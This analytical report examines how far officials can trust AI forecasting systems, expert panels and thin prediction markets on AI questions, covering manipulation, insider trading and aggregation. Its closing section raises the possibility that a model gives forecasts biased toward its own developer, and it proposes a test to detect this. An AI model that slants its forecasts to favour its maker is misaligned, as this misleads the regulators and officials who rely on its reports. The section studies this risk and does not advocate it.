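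The factor of two probably overstates the market's advantage. The market prices in that comparison date from August 2025, when training ended for the newest models. By then about three-quarters of the questions had resolved, so Douven was often comparing the models with a closing price, which reflected almost everything known before the outcome. The models might have learned those outcomes in training, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on the right side of 50% for only 70% of them. OpenAI's three models give a cleaner comparison because their training ended in September 2024, when only 27 of the 208 questions had resolved. Their Brier scores were still much worse than the market's at that date, by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7.

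Douven's models could not search the web, and their combined forecasts on recent questions were worse than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25 (lower is better). On 94 questions that resolved after every model's training had ended, the simple average of the ten larger commercial models scored 0.312, their median scored 0.343 and their average log-odds scored 0.360. Averaging log-odds did worse than simple averaging because it gives more weight to forecasts near 0% or 100%, which were too often wrong.

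Douven then used the earlier questions to train a formula that gives each model its own weight. It scored 0.241 on the 94 recent questions, better than any of the 15 models. Models whose errors differed most from the others' tended to get larger weights. Nine models got negative weights, so a high forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast. Douven concludes that the formula works by using the differences between the models' errors.

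Some of the improvement may come simply from keeping forecasts near 50%, which will make any method look good when every model is overconfident. Douven found another formula that uses only two models and can never produce a probability below 27% or above 73%, yet it scored 0.243. A score of 0.241 is barely better than 0.25, so an official would learn little from this crowd no matter how someone combined its forecasts.

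### Experts, a crowd and three AI systems

Combining forecasts by formula can also go wrong when the forecasters disagree about what has already happened. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) gives several examples. The group compared the Metaculus community's forecasts about possible threats to American democracy with those of AI systems from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. It also asked political scientists six of the questions.

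One question asked whether a senior military leader on active duty would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive position in 2025 or 2026. Metaculus forecasters gave this 7% and Mantic gave it 24%, but Preseen gave it 100% and FutureSearch 99%. Preseen and FutureSearch had noticed that a former vice admiral had filed in January to run for Congress, less than six months after leaving active duty, which met the question's detailed criteria. Metaculus resolved the question as "yes". FutureSearch's evidence also led to a "yes" on a question about a government contract for a company that had donated to a group linked to the president. The Metaculus forecast at the time was 13%.

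In four other cases, one or both of these systems gave a high probability because they counted past events as meeting the criteria, but Bright Line Watch found the evidence insufficient. Preseen gave a 98% chance that a state would lose its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, while FutureSearch gave 61%, Mantic 5% and the Metaculus community 3%.

The median of the four forecasts would have been about 62% for the military question and 33% for the question about state laws. Neither would have been much use to an official. The forecasters mainly disagreed about whether the event had already happened, which someone could check by reading the sources the AI systems cited. When an AI and a human crowd disagree this much, it is worth finding out why before combining their forecasts.

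The Metaculus forecasts and the median AI forecast were closer on questions about 2027 and 2028, which no past event could settle. Their correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.30 for the earlier period. It fell to 0.65 when questions about events that had already happened once in 2025 or 2026 were excluded, so the high agreement came partly from both the Metaculus forecasters and the AIs expecting those events to happen again.

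Some large gaps remained. The Metaculus community gave a 45% chance that the president or another official would direct law enforcement not to enforce a court order, while the three AI systems gave 11%, 15% and 17%. These should not be weighed as three independent forecasts against one, because the AI systems may make similar errors and the Metaculus figure already combines many people's views. If the AI systems' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging three of them reduces the variance only as much as averaging 1.4 independent forecasters would. The systems did sometimes disagree widely, and their forecasts ranged from 27% to 87% on whether at least two judges or legislators would be victims of murder or attempted murder.

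Bright Line Watch adjusted the political scientists' forecasts to make the comparison fair, because experts in earlier surveys had expected more bad events than occurred. After the adjustment, the experts gave a 14% chance that two or more losing candidates in competitive races for governor or the Senate would refuse to concede in 2026. The Metaculus community gave 17%, and the AI systems gave between 26% and 42%. Most of the questions had not resolved when the group published its comparison, so it could not determine who was more accurate. The comparison does show that AI systems can find evidence that a skilled crowd has overlooked, and that someone has to check the systems' reading of the rules.

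### When everyone consults the same model

People who forecast for a panel or a tournament can consult an AI whether or not the organisers provide one. Doing so may improve each person's forecast but make the group's forecast worse. Suppose, for example, that 100 experts each have an error variance of 1, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.1. They all have access to the same AI model, whose errors have a variance of 0.5 and are uncorrelated with theirs.

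| Method | Error variance |
|---|---|
| One expert alone | 1.00 |
| One expert who averages their own forecast with the AI's | 0.38 |
| Average of 100 experts without AI | 0.11 |
| Average of 100 experts who each do the same averaging with the AI | 0.15 |
| Average of 100 experts without AI, then combined once with the AI | 0.09 |

Every expert has a good reason to use the AI, since it cuts their error variance by more than half. But the AI's errors then enter all 100 forecasts, so averaging doesn't cancel them. It works best to collect the experts' independent forecasts first and then add the AI's, with a weight of about 18%.

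The outcome depends on how correlated the experts' errors are before they consult the AI. If the correlation were 0.3 instead of 0.1, perhaps because the experts all read the same newspapers, the average of the AI-assisted forecasts would have a variance of 0.20, compared with 0.31 for the unassisted average. Consulting the AI would then help the group as well, although adding the AI's forecast once at the end would still do slightly better.

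Evidence on how people behave in practice is limited. The experiment with 991 people found no consistent sign that AI assistance hurt the group's average forecast by making individual forecasts less diverse. But it covered only six questions, and participants used a model that few people would have trusted as much as they might trust one that nearly matches the Pros. In Ming's pilot, 24 of the 42 people with access to an AI mostly adopted its answer. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) reviews earlier work and warns that careless use of AI advice can undermine the benefits of human diversity.

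If 80 of 100 experts put the chance of a serious AI incident at about 5%, an official would want to know whether they had reached that figure separately or had asked the same chatbot. Organisers could reduce this problem by asking people for one forecast before they consult an AI and another afterwards. They could also ask which model each person used. A ban on AI would be hard to enforce in an online survey. Telling people to use different models would help only in part, because those models may share some errors, including any tendency to underestimate AI progress.

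## Thin prediction markets on AI

An official who has no expert panel to survey can look up a market price for free at any time. The price aggregates people's forecasts, as a panel's median does, but gives more weight to people who bet more. On most AI questions, few people have bet much. In such a thin market, small trades move the price and errors can go uncorrected for months.

### How trades set the price

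Polymarket and Kalshi use order books, in which traders post the prices at which they will buy or sell. For example, the highest offer to buy a contract that pays $1 if an AI agent causes a serious incident this year might be 8 cents, while sellers offer 200 contracts at 12 cents, 300 at 15 cents and more at 20 cents. Websites usually present the midpoint between the highest buying price and the lowest selling price, here 10 cents, as a 10% probability. If someone pays $69 for the 500 cheapest contracts, the lowest selling price becomes 20 cents and the midpoint rises to 14 cents. Readers can't tell from the new price whether the buyer learned of a real danger or was just careless.

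Relative to price, the gap between the best buying and selling prices is widest for unlikely events. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) analyses 600 of Polymarket's more active markets, using order books recorded over 52 days in early 2026. For contracts between 40 and 60 cents, the typical gap was about 4% of the price, or 2 cents on a 50-cent contract. Below 10 cents it was 18%, and in a quarter of those markets it was at least 40%. With a 40% gap around a midpoint of 5 cents, buyers offer 4 cents and sellers want 6. Dubach suggests dealers charge more here because of the risk they carry. A dealer who sells a "yes" contract for 5 cents can gain 5 cents but lose 95. Most of the 600 markets were about cryptocurrency or sport, so the gaps on AI contracts may be different.

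Other markets use an automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price, so people can trade even when nobody else is online. The best known is the economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic rule. If traders hold *Y* "yes" contracts and *N* "no" contracts, they must have paid in a total that rises and falls with

*C* = *b* × ln(e^(*Y*/*b*) + e^(*N*/*b*))

The price of "yes" is e^(*Y*/*b*) divided by the sum in brackets. Someone who buys only "yes" contracts leaves *N* unchanged, so the cost of moving the price from *p*₀ to *p*₁ simplifies to

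cost = *b* × ln[(1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*₁)]

Whoever sets up the market chooses *b*, which determines how much money it takes to move the price. With a *b* of $1,000, moving the price from 10% to 30% costs 1,000 × ln(0.9/0.7), or about $251. With a *b* of $100, it costs about $25.

*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes a related rule that Manifold uses for trades in its play money, mana. In the rule's simplest form, the market maker holds a stock of "yes" contracts and a stock of "no" contracts, and keeps the product of the two numbers constant. Suppose it starts with 100 of each, which gives a price of 50%. A trader who spends 25 mana on "yes" adds 25 contracts to each stock, and the market maker then gives the trader 45 "yes" contracts, leaving 80 "yes" and 125 "no" (80 × 125 = 100 × 100). The price is now 125/205, or 61%. When Rasooly and Rozzi ran their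 experiment, a dollar bought 100 mana, so anyone could have moved this market by 11 percentage points for 25 cents.

### How much money is behind AI contracts

Prediction markets as a whole are no longer small. Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026) attributes that figure to the investment firm a16z. Little of the trading is on questions a regulator would ask. Mancino, Sevim and colleagues (2026) found in *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* that sport, politics and cryptocurrency made up 92% of Polymarket's trading between January 2024 and March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that trading on the football World Cup had reached $24.2 billion on Kalshi by July 14.

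Some of the busiest AI contracts are bets on who will have the best AI model at the end of the month. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) explains that Polymarket and Kalshi both settle them by Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes on their answers. Polymarket traders bet on which company will lead, while Kalshi traders bet on named models. Kalshi also checks the ranking two hours earlier than Polymarket, and in three of the fifteen months to October 2026 none of its listed models won. A price of 97% for Google on Polymarket is therefore a forecast about a popularity ranking at noon on a particular day, and it contains almost no information about whether Google's model is dangerous.

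Contracts on AGI are much thinner. On May 11, 2026, Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* showed a Polymarket price of 14 cents, $9,100 in standing offers and $10 of trading in the previous day. Struct's page on the same contract lists trades of about $1.60 to $50, some 16 hours apart. Kalshi has a similar contract. CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024), a US regulator's register, says it is about whether OpenAI will "claim" to have achieved AGI. According to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, OpenAI's own announcement settles the contract. It would pay out if OpenAI announced AGI under a generous definition, and would pay nothing if another company built AGI first.

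Anyone can create a market on Manifold, so it has many more AI questions. Its *Will we get AGI before 2029?* shows 29%, while *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?* shows 50%. The second market has a later deadline and a different definition, but also only ten traders. Markets about harm are just as small, judging by those in Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a list of one user's markets. In April 2026, Struct's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* included a contract on a moratorium on AI data centres. PredictMarketCap, a site that tracks several exchanges, lists one on a downturn in the AI industry.

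| Contract | Exchange | Trading volume | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2026 World Cup | Kalshi | Over $1.2 billion | Fortune |
| Trump wins the 2024 election | Polymarket | $818 million | Mancino and colleagues |
| Best AI model, December 2025 | Polymarket | $36.3 million | DeFi Rate |
| Best AI model, October 2026 | Polymarket | $4.2 million | DeFi Rate |
| Best AI model, October 2026 | Kalshi | $97,000 | DeFi Rate |
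| AI industry downturn by the end of 2026 | Polymarket | $1.8 million | PredictMarketCap |
| AI data centre moratorium before 2027 | Polymarket | $25,100 at most | Struct |
| AGI before 2029 | Manifold | 94,000 mana, 249 traders | Manifold |
| AGI by 2030 | Manifold | 291 mana, 10 traders | Manifold |
| Grok causes a disaster before 2030 | Manifold | 239 mana, 10 traders | Accrue |

Websites count volume in different ways, so only large differences in this table mean much. In January 2026, Polymarket traders could bet that the Chinese company Meituan would have the best AI model, which it did not. Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January* puts that contract's volume at $7.5 million, about a quarter of the total for all companies that month. Struct's *Will Meituan have the best AI model at the end of January* puts it at $258,000. This may be because some sites count every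 contract as $1, even if the buyer paid 3 cents. Mancino and colleagues also warn that adding up both sides of each trade counts the same money twice. An official who saw only the $7.5 million figure might think that traders had seriously scrutinized Meituan's chances.

### Why distant prices are biased

A trader who buys a contract that settles in ten years gives up the return the money could have earned elsewhere. If that return is 5% a year, a contract with an even chance of paying $1 is worth $0.50/1.05¹⁰ today, or about 31 cents. An official who read this price as a probability would underestimate the chance of the event by about 19 percentage points.

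The opposite bet is also worth only 31 cents. On Polymarket, "yes" and "no" contracts on the same question together pay $1, so their prices should add up to $1. Nobody who wants a 5% return will buy "yes" above 31 cents, or buy "no" when "yes" costs less than 69 cents. If everyone holds contracts until they settle, nobody has a reason to correct a "yes" price between 31 and 69 cents. Traders who expect the price to move soon can buy now and sell before settlement, which narrows this range, but in a thin market they may not find a buyer.

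For unlikely events, the bias can make risks look much larger than they are. If an AI disaster has a 2% chance of happening within ten years, a "no" contract is worth about 60 cents today ($0.98/1.05¹⁰), so betting against the disaster is worthwhile only if "yes" costs more than about 40 cents. Even on a one-year contract, "yes" can cost nearly 5 cents for an event everyone knows is impossible. A 4-cent price for a disaster next year is therefore weak evidence that anyone expects it.

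Interest on traders' holdings reduces the problem. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, reports that Kalshi pays 3.25% a year on eligible holdings. If it paid this on the full value of a position for ten years, the even-chance contract would be worth about 42 cents instead of 31. Betting against the disaster with a 2% chance would become worthwhile once "yes" cost more than about 17 cents, which is still far above 2 cents.

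Contracts on human extinction have the same flaw as a prize for predicting a catastrophe, and paying interest on the money traders put in does not fix it. Traders can collect only if humanity survives, and in that case only "no" contracts pay. Someone who thinks extinction has a 1% chance and someone who thinks it has a 40% chance therefore have the same financial reason to buy "no" and none to buy "yes", so an official cannot use the price to judge which of them is right.

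People trade such contracts on Manifold, perhaps to express an opinion. A comment on *AI Doom Markets*, a post that lists many of them, calls them "mana-weighted polls". They are worse than ordinary polls in one respect, because they give more weight to people with more mana. The problem is milder for less extreme disasters, but a trader who expects an AI-enabled attack to shut down the banks may still doubt that the exchange will be able to pay.

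### Trading volume and accuracy

Heavily traded markets seem to be more accurate in some cases, but the evidence is weaker than the exchanges' advertising suggests. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026), written by the person who runs FutureSearch, examined thousands of contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. It found that higher volume went with better accuracy among the markets that lasted at least 90 days, which were about a quarter of the sample. Shorter markets showed no statistically significant relationship. The result does not prove that money improves accuracy, since people may bet more on questions that are easier to forecast.

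The same analysis found that potentially useful markets had not become more accurate since early 2025, although the industry had grown enormously, mostly in sport, cryptocurrency and entertainment. The author judges the AI markets too poor to help anyone choose a supplier or a regulation. FutureSearch sells competing forecasts, but the trading figures support the criticism.

Mancino and colleagues are more positive. They studied 679 resolved contracts from among Polymarket's 1,000 largest, and counted a contract as well calibrated if its price a week before the end was within 25 cents of the eventual payout. About three-quarters passed. However, this is a poor test of calibration, because a sensible forecast can fail it. Seven days before the 2024 US election, a contract on Trump's victory cost 67 cents. It failed the test when he won, though 67% may have been a reasonable forecast. Contracts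 also pass easily when the outcome is already obvious a week ahead. Mancino and colleagues say that their result applies only to the largest markets.

Some misses in that study are a warning for anyone hoping to use markets to detect AI incidents early. A week before the deadline, traders gave a 17% chance that the US would strike Iran by February 28, 2026, and a 2% chance that Iran's supreme leader would be out of power by then. Both happened. Thinner markets can also miss more gradual dangers. Asterisk reports that Kalshi's early contracts on COVID-19 attracted about $8,000 each. In one, traders gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass a threshold in the last week of December 2021, just before the Omicron variant pushed them over it. The article concludes that markets are useful for monitoring risks already in the news but not for discovering new ones, because a story has to be big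 before it attracts traders.

Prices can also be wrong in a consistent direction. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that political contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket tended to be priced too close to 50%, so that events priced at 80 cents happened more than 80% of the time. The error varied with the subject, the time remaining and the size of the trades. An official could correct for it if researchers had measured it for AI contracts, but few of those have resolved.

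Prediction markets can be accurate without real money. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, prices on Manifold, which uses play money, are generally well calibrated, and in one study of the 2022 US midterm elections they were more accurate than those of real-money markets. Rasooly and Rozzi also cite earlier research which concluded that traders' knowledge and motivation mattered more than whether they could win cash. A play-money market with 249 interested traders may therefore be a better source on AGI than a real-money market with $10 of trading a day. A market with ten traders is unlikely to be a good source, whether or not it uses real money.

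### Can someone buy a better-looking number?

The traditional defence of prediction markets is that manipulation corrects itself, because better-informed traders can profit by moving the price back. In the earlier example with a *b* of $1,000, a company that wants a risk to look serious pays $251 to move the price from 10% to 30% and receives about 1,350 "yes" contracts. If the true chance is 10%, these are worth $135 on average, so the company expects to lose $116. Another trader can buy "no" until the price returns to 10%, and expects to gain the same $116.

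The argument holds only if some traders have their own reasons for believing that 10% is right, notice the change, have enough money to act and find the profit worth the wait. Moving the price back costs about $1,099, so a gain of $116 is a return of about 11%. That is attractive if the contract settles within a year, but over ten years it is only about 1% a year, less than a savings account might pay. A manipulated price on a distant AI risk could therefore last even if everyone knew it was wrong.

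Rasooly and Rozzi tested how long pricing errors last by creating them. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they bet on 817 Manifold markets, many of them about AI. They pushed the price up 5 percentage points in a randomly chosen third of the markets, pushed it down 5 points in another third, and left the rest alone. If other traders had fully corrected the prices, the 10-point gap between the first two groups would have disappeared.

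| Time after the bets | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.3 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Most of the correction in the first month came in the first week. The researchers explain this with a model in which traders partly learn from the price. Someone who sees a contract rise from 30% to 35% may assume that the buyer knew something, and raise her estimate. If traders deferred completely to the price, nobody would correct it. A small change may be especially persuasive because the new price still looks plausible.

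The prices in these markets were easy to move. The markets had 27 traders on average, and Rasooly and Rozzi left out any that would have cost more than 200 mana, or $2, to move by 5 points. A smaller follow-up, using a currency that users could exchange for dollars, gave broadly similar results. The experiment does not show that anyone could do the same to a presidential election contract with hundreds of millions of dollars behind it, but many of the AI markets in the table above are as small as those in the experiment, or smaller.

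Markets with more traders and more trading recovered better, as did markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, since traders could compare the price with another forecast. Agreement about the right answer should help too. In an earlier experiment at racetracks, the effect of large bets vanished within about 20 minutes, and Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that regular bettors may have broadly agreed on what the odds should be. The XPT showed that there is no such agreement on AI risk, so a trader who sees an odd price has less reason to be sure it is wrong.

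### What AI traders change

AI systems could do some of the trading that thin markets need to correct their prices. A person is unlikely to spend an afternoon researching a contract to make $50. Alexander paid $8 for a forecast from FutureSearch's system, which took five minutes, and a company that runs its own system may pay less. Bots can check hundreds of small markets a week and correct obvious mistakes soon after they appear. They can also post offers to buy and sell, which narrows the gap between buying and selling prices and makes trading cheaper. However, anyone who posts standing offers risks trading with an insider, such as an employee who knows a model's release date, so the gap may stay wide on contracts where insiders have an advantage.

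Alexander also met the founder of an AI forecasting company who said that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. This is an anecdote, and founders whose bots lost money have less reason to tell their stories. Even if it is true, profits on hundreds of unrelated contracts are not evidence of skill at forecasting AI risk. The founder did not expect to repeat these returns, because his system had used up the easy profits and similar systems had begun to compete with it. Alexander adds that a trader can often put only a few thousand dollars into a mispriced contract before the price corrects, which suggests that errors on the busier exchanges may already be short-lived.

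*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a more systematic trial, in which another team gave six leading AI models real money to trade for 57 days. All six lost money on Kalshi, between 16% and 30.8% of their stake, while the average loss on Polymarket was only 1.1%. Such a large difference suggests that the results depended on more than forecasting skill. A trader with accurate forecasts can still lose money by betting too much or at the wrong moment, and a reckless trader can profit by luck.

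Nechepurenko and Shuvalov propose scoring bots by how much their Brier scores improve on the market price's, so a bot that copies the price scores zero. They calculate that an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.02 requires about 350 resolved forecasts, and that an improvement of 0.01 requires about four times as many. Asterisk counted only dozens of AI markets on the two big exchanges, so it could take years to establish that any bot improves on the prices of AI contracts.

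More bots will not necessarily make a price more reliable. Li and colleagues tested six models without search tools on events that happened after their training. The models' squared errors had an average correlation of 0.62, though this is partly because some questions were harder than others. If a hundred bots run on similar models and share a mistake about how fast AI is progressing, they will trade in the same direction. The price will then be wrong despite high trading volume and a narrow gap between buyers' and sellers' prices.

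Some bots in benchmarks adjust their forecasts towards the market price, which creates a different problem. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, they would be the traders who learn from the price and leave errors in place. If a manipulator moved a contract from 10% to 15%, these bots would treat the new price as information. Rasooly and Rozzi note that bots looking for mispriced contracts already did much of the trading on Manifold during their experiment, yet the errors lasted for at least 60 days. Those bots were much less capable than today's, so the result may not hold now. Repeating the experiment would be cheap and would show whether better AI traders correct the errors.

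### Before quoting a price

An official who wants to cite the 14% price for OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027 should first read the contract's settlement rule, which depends on an announcement, not on what the technology can do. If she is concerned about dangerous capabilities, she needs a different forecast, however much money people have bet on this one.

She should then open the order book and work out what it would cost to move the price by 5 or 10 points. With $9,100 in standing offers spread over many prices, it would probably cost less than a consultant's report. The latest trade may be hours old and worth less than $2, so she should look at the current buying and selling prices and at how the midpoint between them has moved over several weeks. If it jumped recently, she should check whether any news explains the change. The total volume is less useful because it may include bets made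 months ago on different information.

The cost of tying up money until a contract settles can distort its price. This cost is negligible for a contract that settles within weeks, but over a year it can account for several percentage points of the price. Over ten years, the price may be nearly useless as a forecast unless the exchange pays interest. A price is also useless if a "yes" outcome would leave the winners unable to collect. Contracts that apply only if a government adopts a certain policy need particular care because they divide an already small group of traders.

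It helps to compare a thin market's price with a forecast from people or systems that did not see it. If the two are far apart, the price may reflect information that the forecasters lack, or nobody may have bothered to correct it. A minister is unlikely to mistake the price for a considered forecast if it is quoted with the date, the contract's rule and the amount of trading: "On May 11, 2026, a contract that pays $1 if OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 cost about 14 cents, with $10 of trading in the previous day."

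## Who has a stake in the forecast

An OpenAI employee could buy the contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI, which OpenAI's own announcement would settle. Many other people who make, sell, pay for or quote AI forecasts also stand to gain from a particular number. These interests are a reason to check a forecast, but they do not show that anyone distorted it. Showing distortion requires working out what the forecast would have been without the interest, which hardly anyone has tried to do in AI forecasting.

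Crane (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, studied traders in Kalshi's 2024 election markets, of whom 86% were male and half were under 30. Where traders lived helped predict which side they bet on, but this link weakened the more they traded and disappeared among those with more than 100 trades. That group did most of the trading, and traders' politics did not bias the prices. On PredictIt in 2016, where nobody could put more than $850 into a contract, bets followed party registration more closely. An AGI market with ten traders may be more like PredictIt, because it may have nobody who trades heavily for profit. Traders' hopes and fears about AI could then affect the price.

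### Employees who know the answer

Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee over trades on prediction markets. According to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, the executive Fidji Simo told staff that the employee had used confidential company information. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades.

The other evidence about OpenAI is circumstantial. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 bets from 60 accounts since March 2023 as suspicious. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. Two days after the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, another new account bet that he would return and won over $16,000. This bet is weaker evidence because the press was already reporting talks about his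 return.

In December 2025, several Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13. It released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and The Information reported that four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them. Nobody has shown that the accounts' owners worked at OpenAI. According to *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026), 87.5% of documented insider cases on Polymarket involved contracts like these, on whether something would happen by a certain date. Many questions about AI have this form, and a company's employees may know its release dates weeks ahead.

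Lists of suspicious trades can make insider trading look more common than it is. Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, searched two years of Polymarket trades for signs of insider trading, such as unusually large bets placed shortly before an event. They reported that 69.9% of the flagged bets made money, and called the total profit of about $143 million "almost certainly a lower bound" on insiders' profits. But a trader who buys contracts at 75 cents should win about three-quarters of the time without inside information. Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, report that in a later version of the study, prices implied that 74.35% of the flagged positions would win, and 75.03% did. The most suspicious trades did much better than their prices implied, but the later version no longer presents the $143 million as a lower bound.

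### The case against a Google engineer

The most detailed allegations concern a Google software engineer, Michele Spagnuolo. The US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that he used confidential data to bet on Google's "Year in Search" rankings (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, May 27, 2026). He allegedly risked about $2.75 million between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. Prosecutors charged him with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, is seeking penalties, repayment and a trading ban in a parallel civil case (CFTC, 2026).

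The bets were about popular searches, but the case matters for AI because Google is also a leading AI developer. In a statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Google Employee Accused of Insider Trading on Polymarket*, Google called the bets a serious breach of policy and said all employees could use the tool that held the data. If a company shares a model's release date as widely, thousands of people could place a similar bet.

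Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the criminal charges. According to the Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), they did not flatly deny that he had used internal information. They argued that the contracts were ordinary bets and not "swaps", financial instruments that the CFTC regulates. They also argued that US law did not apply to an Italian living in Zurich who used a non-US platform, and that the information had no commercial value to Google.

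The argument about swaps could affect every case of this kind. *How 'Swap' Fight Underpins Prediction Market Enforcement*, written by lawyers for Law360, says that federal enforcement powers depend on how the courts resolve it. *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Manhattan decided in November that one platform's sports contracts were not swaps. That ruling makes Spagnuolo's prosecution less certain to succeed, although it does not bind the judge in his case, which concerns search rankings rather than sport.

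The argument about commercial value could matter more for AI safety. Mitts and Ofir explain that wire fraud requires the stolen information to have had commercial value to its owner. A release date probably meets this test, but it is less clear that a secret report of a model behaving dangerously would, although a regulator has much more reason to care about it.

### Do insiders make prices more accurate?

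Some legal scholars welcome traders who know more than others. In *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Haugh, Holden and Turk describe a man who timed rehearsals of the national anthem from outside the Super Bowl stadium and reportedly made more than $50,000 betting on its length. He betrayed no confidence, and his bets should have made the price more accurate. Haugh, Holden and Turk would ban trading on information that someone obtained or used in breach of a duty, but allow other advantages. Macey and Enriques argue similarly that an accurate price is the only useful thing a prediction market produces.

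Stolen information can also make a price more accurate, but insiders seem to contribute little overall. Macey and Enriques cite an analysis of all Polymarket trades that found that about 3% of accounts, mostly using public information, produced much of the market's accuracy. The analysis identified 967 likely insider accounts out of 1.72 million, which accounted for 0.2% of the trading. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* cites 1,950 candidates from the same research team, so the count seems to depend heavily on the criteria.

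Insiders can also profit without revealing much to observers. One trader put $38,533 into contracts on Venezuela's president losing power by the end of January 2026, at an average price of about 7 cents, and made roughly $485,000. Macey and Enriques say the trades apparently had little effect on the price. An official watching the market would have had almost no warning. For the US strike on Iran in February, one suspected insider began buying 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price still implied a 17% chance. Even if such purchases had corrected the price immediately, officials would have had about an hour to act.

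Other traders lose money to insiders and may protect themselves by offering worse prices. Suppose a dealer thinks there is a 30% chance that a company will release a model by Friday. One trader in ten knows the answer, and the others buy "yes" or "no" at random. The next trader will buy "yes" 55% of the time if the release is coming and 45% of the time if it is not. A purchase of "yes" should raise the dealer's estimate to 34%, and a purchase of "no" should lower it to 26%. To break even, the dealer has to sell "yes" at 34 cents and buy it at 26 cents, a gap of 8 cents. If three traders in ten are insiders, the prices become 44 and 19 cents, a gap of 25 cents.

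Macey and Enriques reply that wide gaps do less harm here than in the stock market, because companies do not raise money on prediction markets. That is a good argument against copying all of securities law. But if the price is the market's only useful product, an official can learn very little from a contract that nobody will buy for more than 19 cents or sell for less than 44. This is a particular problem for AI contracts, which already have few traders.

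Insider trades can also reveal secrets. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes an analysis by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit research group, which found 152 accounts that had won an average of 97.2% of their bets on military events. The group seems to have selected accounts partly because they had won long-shot bets, so the high win rate is less surprising. More worryingly, hours before the US began bombing Iran, two other traders copied one suspicious account with bets of $200,000 and $100,000. Foreign governments can watch the same trades. If new accounts suddenly bet that an AI company will disclose a security breach by Friday, hackers may start looking for a flaw that the company has not yet fixed.

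### Bets that reward people for causing the event

A trader who can cause an event can control the outcome as well as know about it in advance. Former congressman George Santos traded on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address while posting misleading messages about his plans. Macey and Enriques report that he accepted a three-year trading ban in a CFTC settlement and had to pay about $35,000 in penalties and forfeited profits.

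Several AI contracts have a similar weakness because insiders can influence the outcome. OpenAI's leaders can decide whether to announce AGI, and an engineer may be able to cause an outage or delay a release. Traders can also interfere with the measurement that settles a contract. Haugh and colleagues report that French authorities are investigating whether someone used a hair dryer on an airport temperature sensor to win bets on the weather. Contracts on the "best AI model" depend on users' votes on Arena, so a trader might try to organise votes for a particular model.

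Macey and Enriques would stop exchanges from listing contracts whose outcomes a few people can control, unless the contracts have a serious use such as protecting businesses against losses. They compare this to life insurance, which the law allows people to buy only on a life whose loss would harm them, because a stranger with a policy would have a financial reason to want the insured person dead. For the same reason, they would forbid contracts on a biological attack, one of the examples that helped end a Pentagon-funded prediction market in 2003.

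Traders have little temptation to cause an AI incident if they can win very little money from it. Nobody could have made millions from an AGI contract with $9,100 in standing offers. But if officials began to rely on such markets and more money came in, the reward for causing an incident would grow. Banning exchanges from listing contracts seems right for specific AI incidents that one person could cause. Officials could still put those questions to an expert panel, where a panellist who predicted an attack would get a slightly better score if it happened but could not increase the reward by buying more contracts.

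### Models that forecast their makers' affairs

AI developers want their models to rank highly in forecasting tournaments, and they may also prefer forecasts that make their products look successful and the risks look small. A regulator might ask Claude whether Anthropic will report a serious incident, or ask a GPT model whether Congress will restrict OpenAI. Training might make a model too optimistic about its maker, even if nobody at the company intended it. A model trained to sound impartial could also overcorrect and be too pessimistic.

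There is very little measured evidence either way. Published comparisons of forecasting bots mainly report overall accuracy, which would not reveal a bias that appeared only on questions about one company.

Researchers could test for bias toward a model's maker before the outcomes are known. Suppose Claude gives an average probability of 60% to outcomes that would be good for Anthropic, while other companies' models give them 52%. On outcomes that would be good for Anthropic's rivals, Claude gives 55% and the others give 53%. Claude is then 8 points higher than the other models on the first kind of question but only 2 points higher on the second, and that 6-point difference would be a warning sign. If the gap between models typically varies by about 15 points from question to question, the test would need roughly 100 questions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

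The difference could also mean that Claude has more information about Anthropic. Researchers could repeat the test with an invented company name and then check the forecasts against the outcomes, though the other details may still identify the company. Until then, as a precaution, a regulator can get forecasts from several developers' models and check whether those from the company's own model differ from the rest.

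Confidentiality is a separate problem. A ministry that asks an OpenAI model about a possible investigation of OpenAI may be sending the question to the company's own servers. A model that the ministry runs itself would be safer for such questions, even if it is slightly less accurate.

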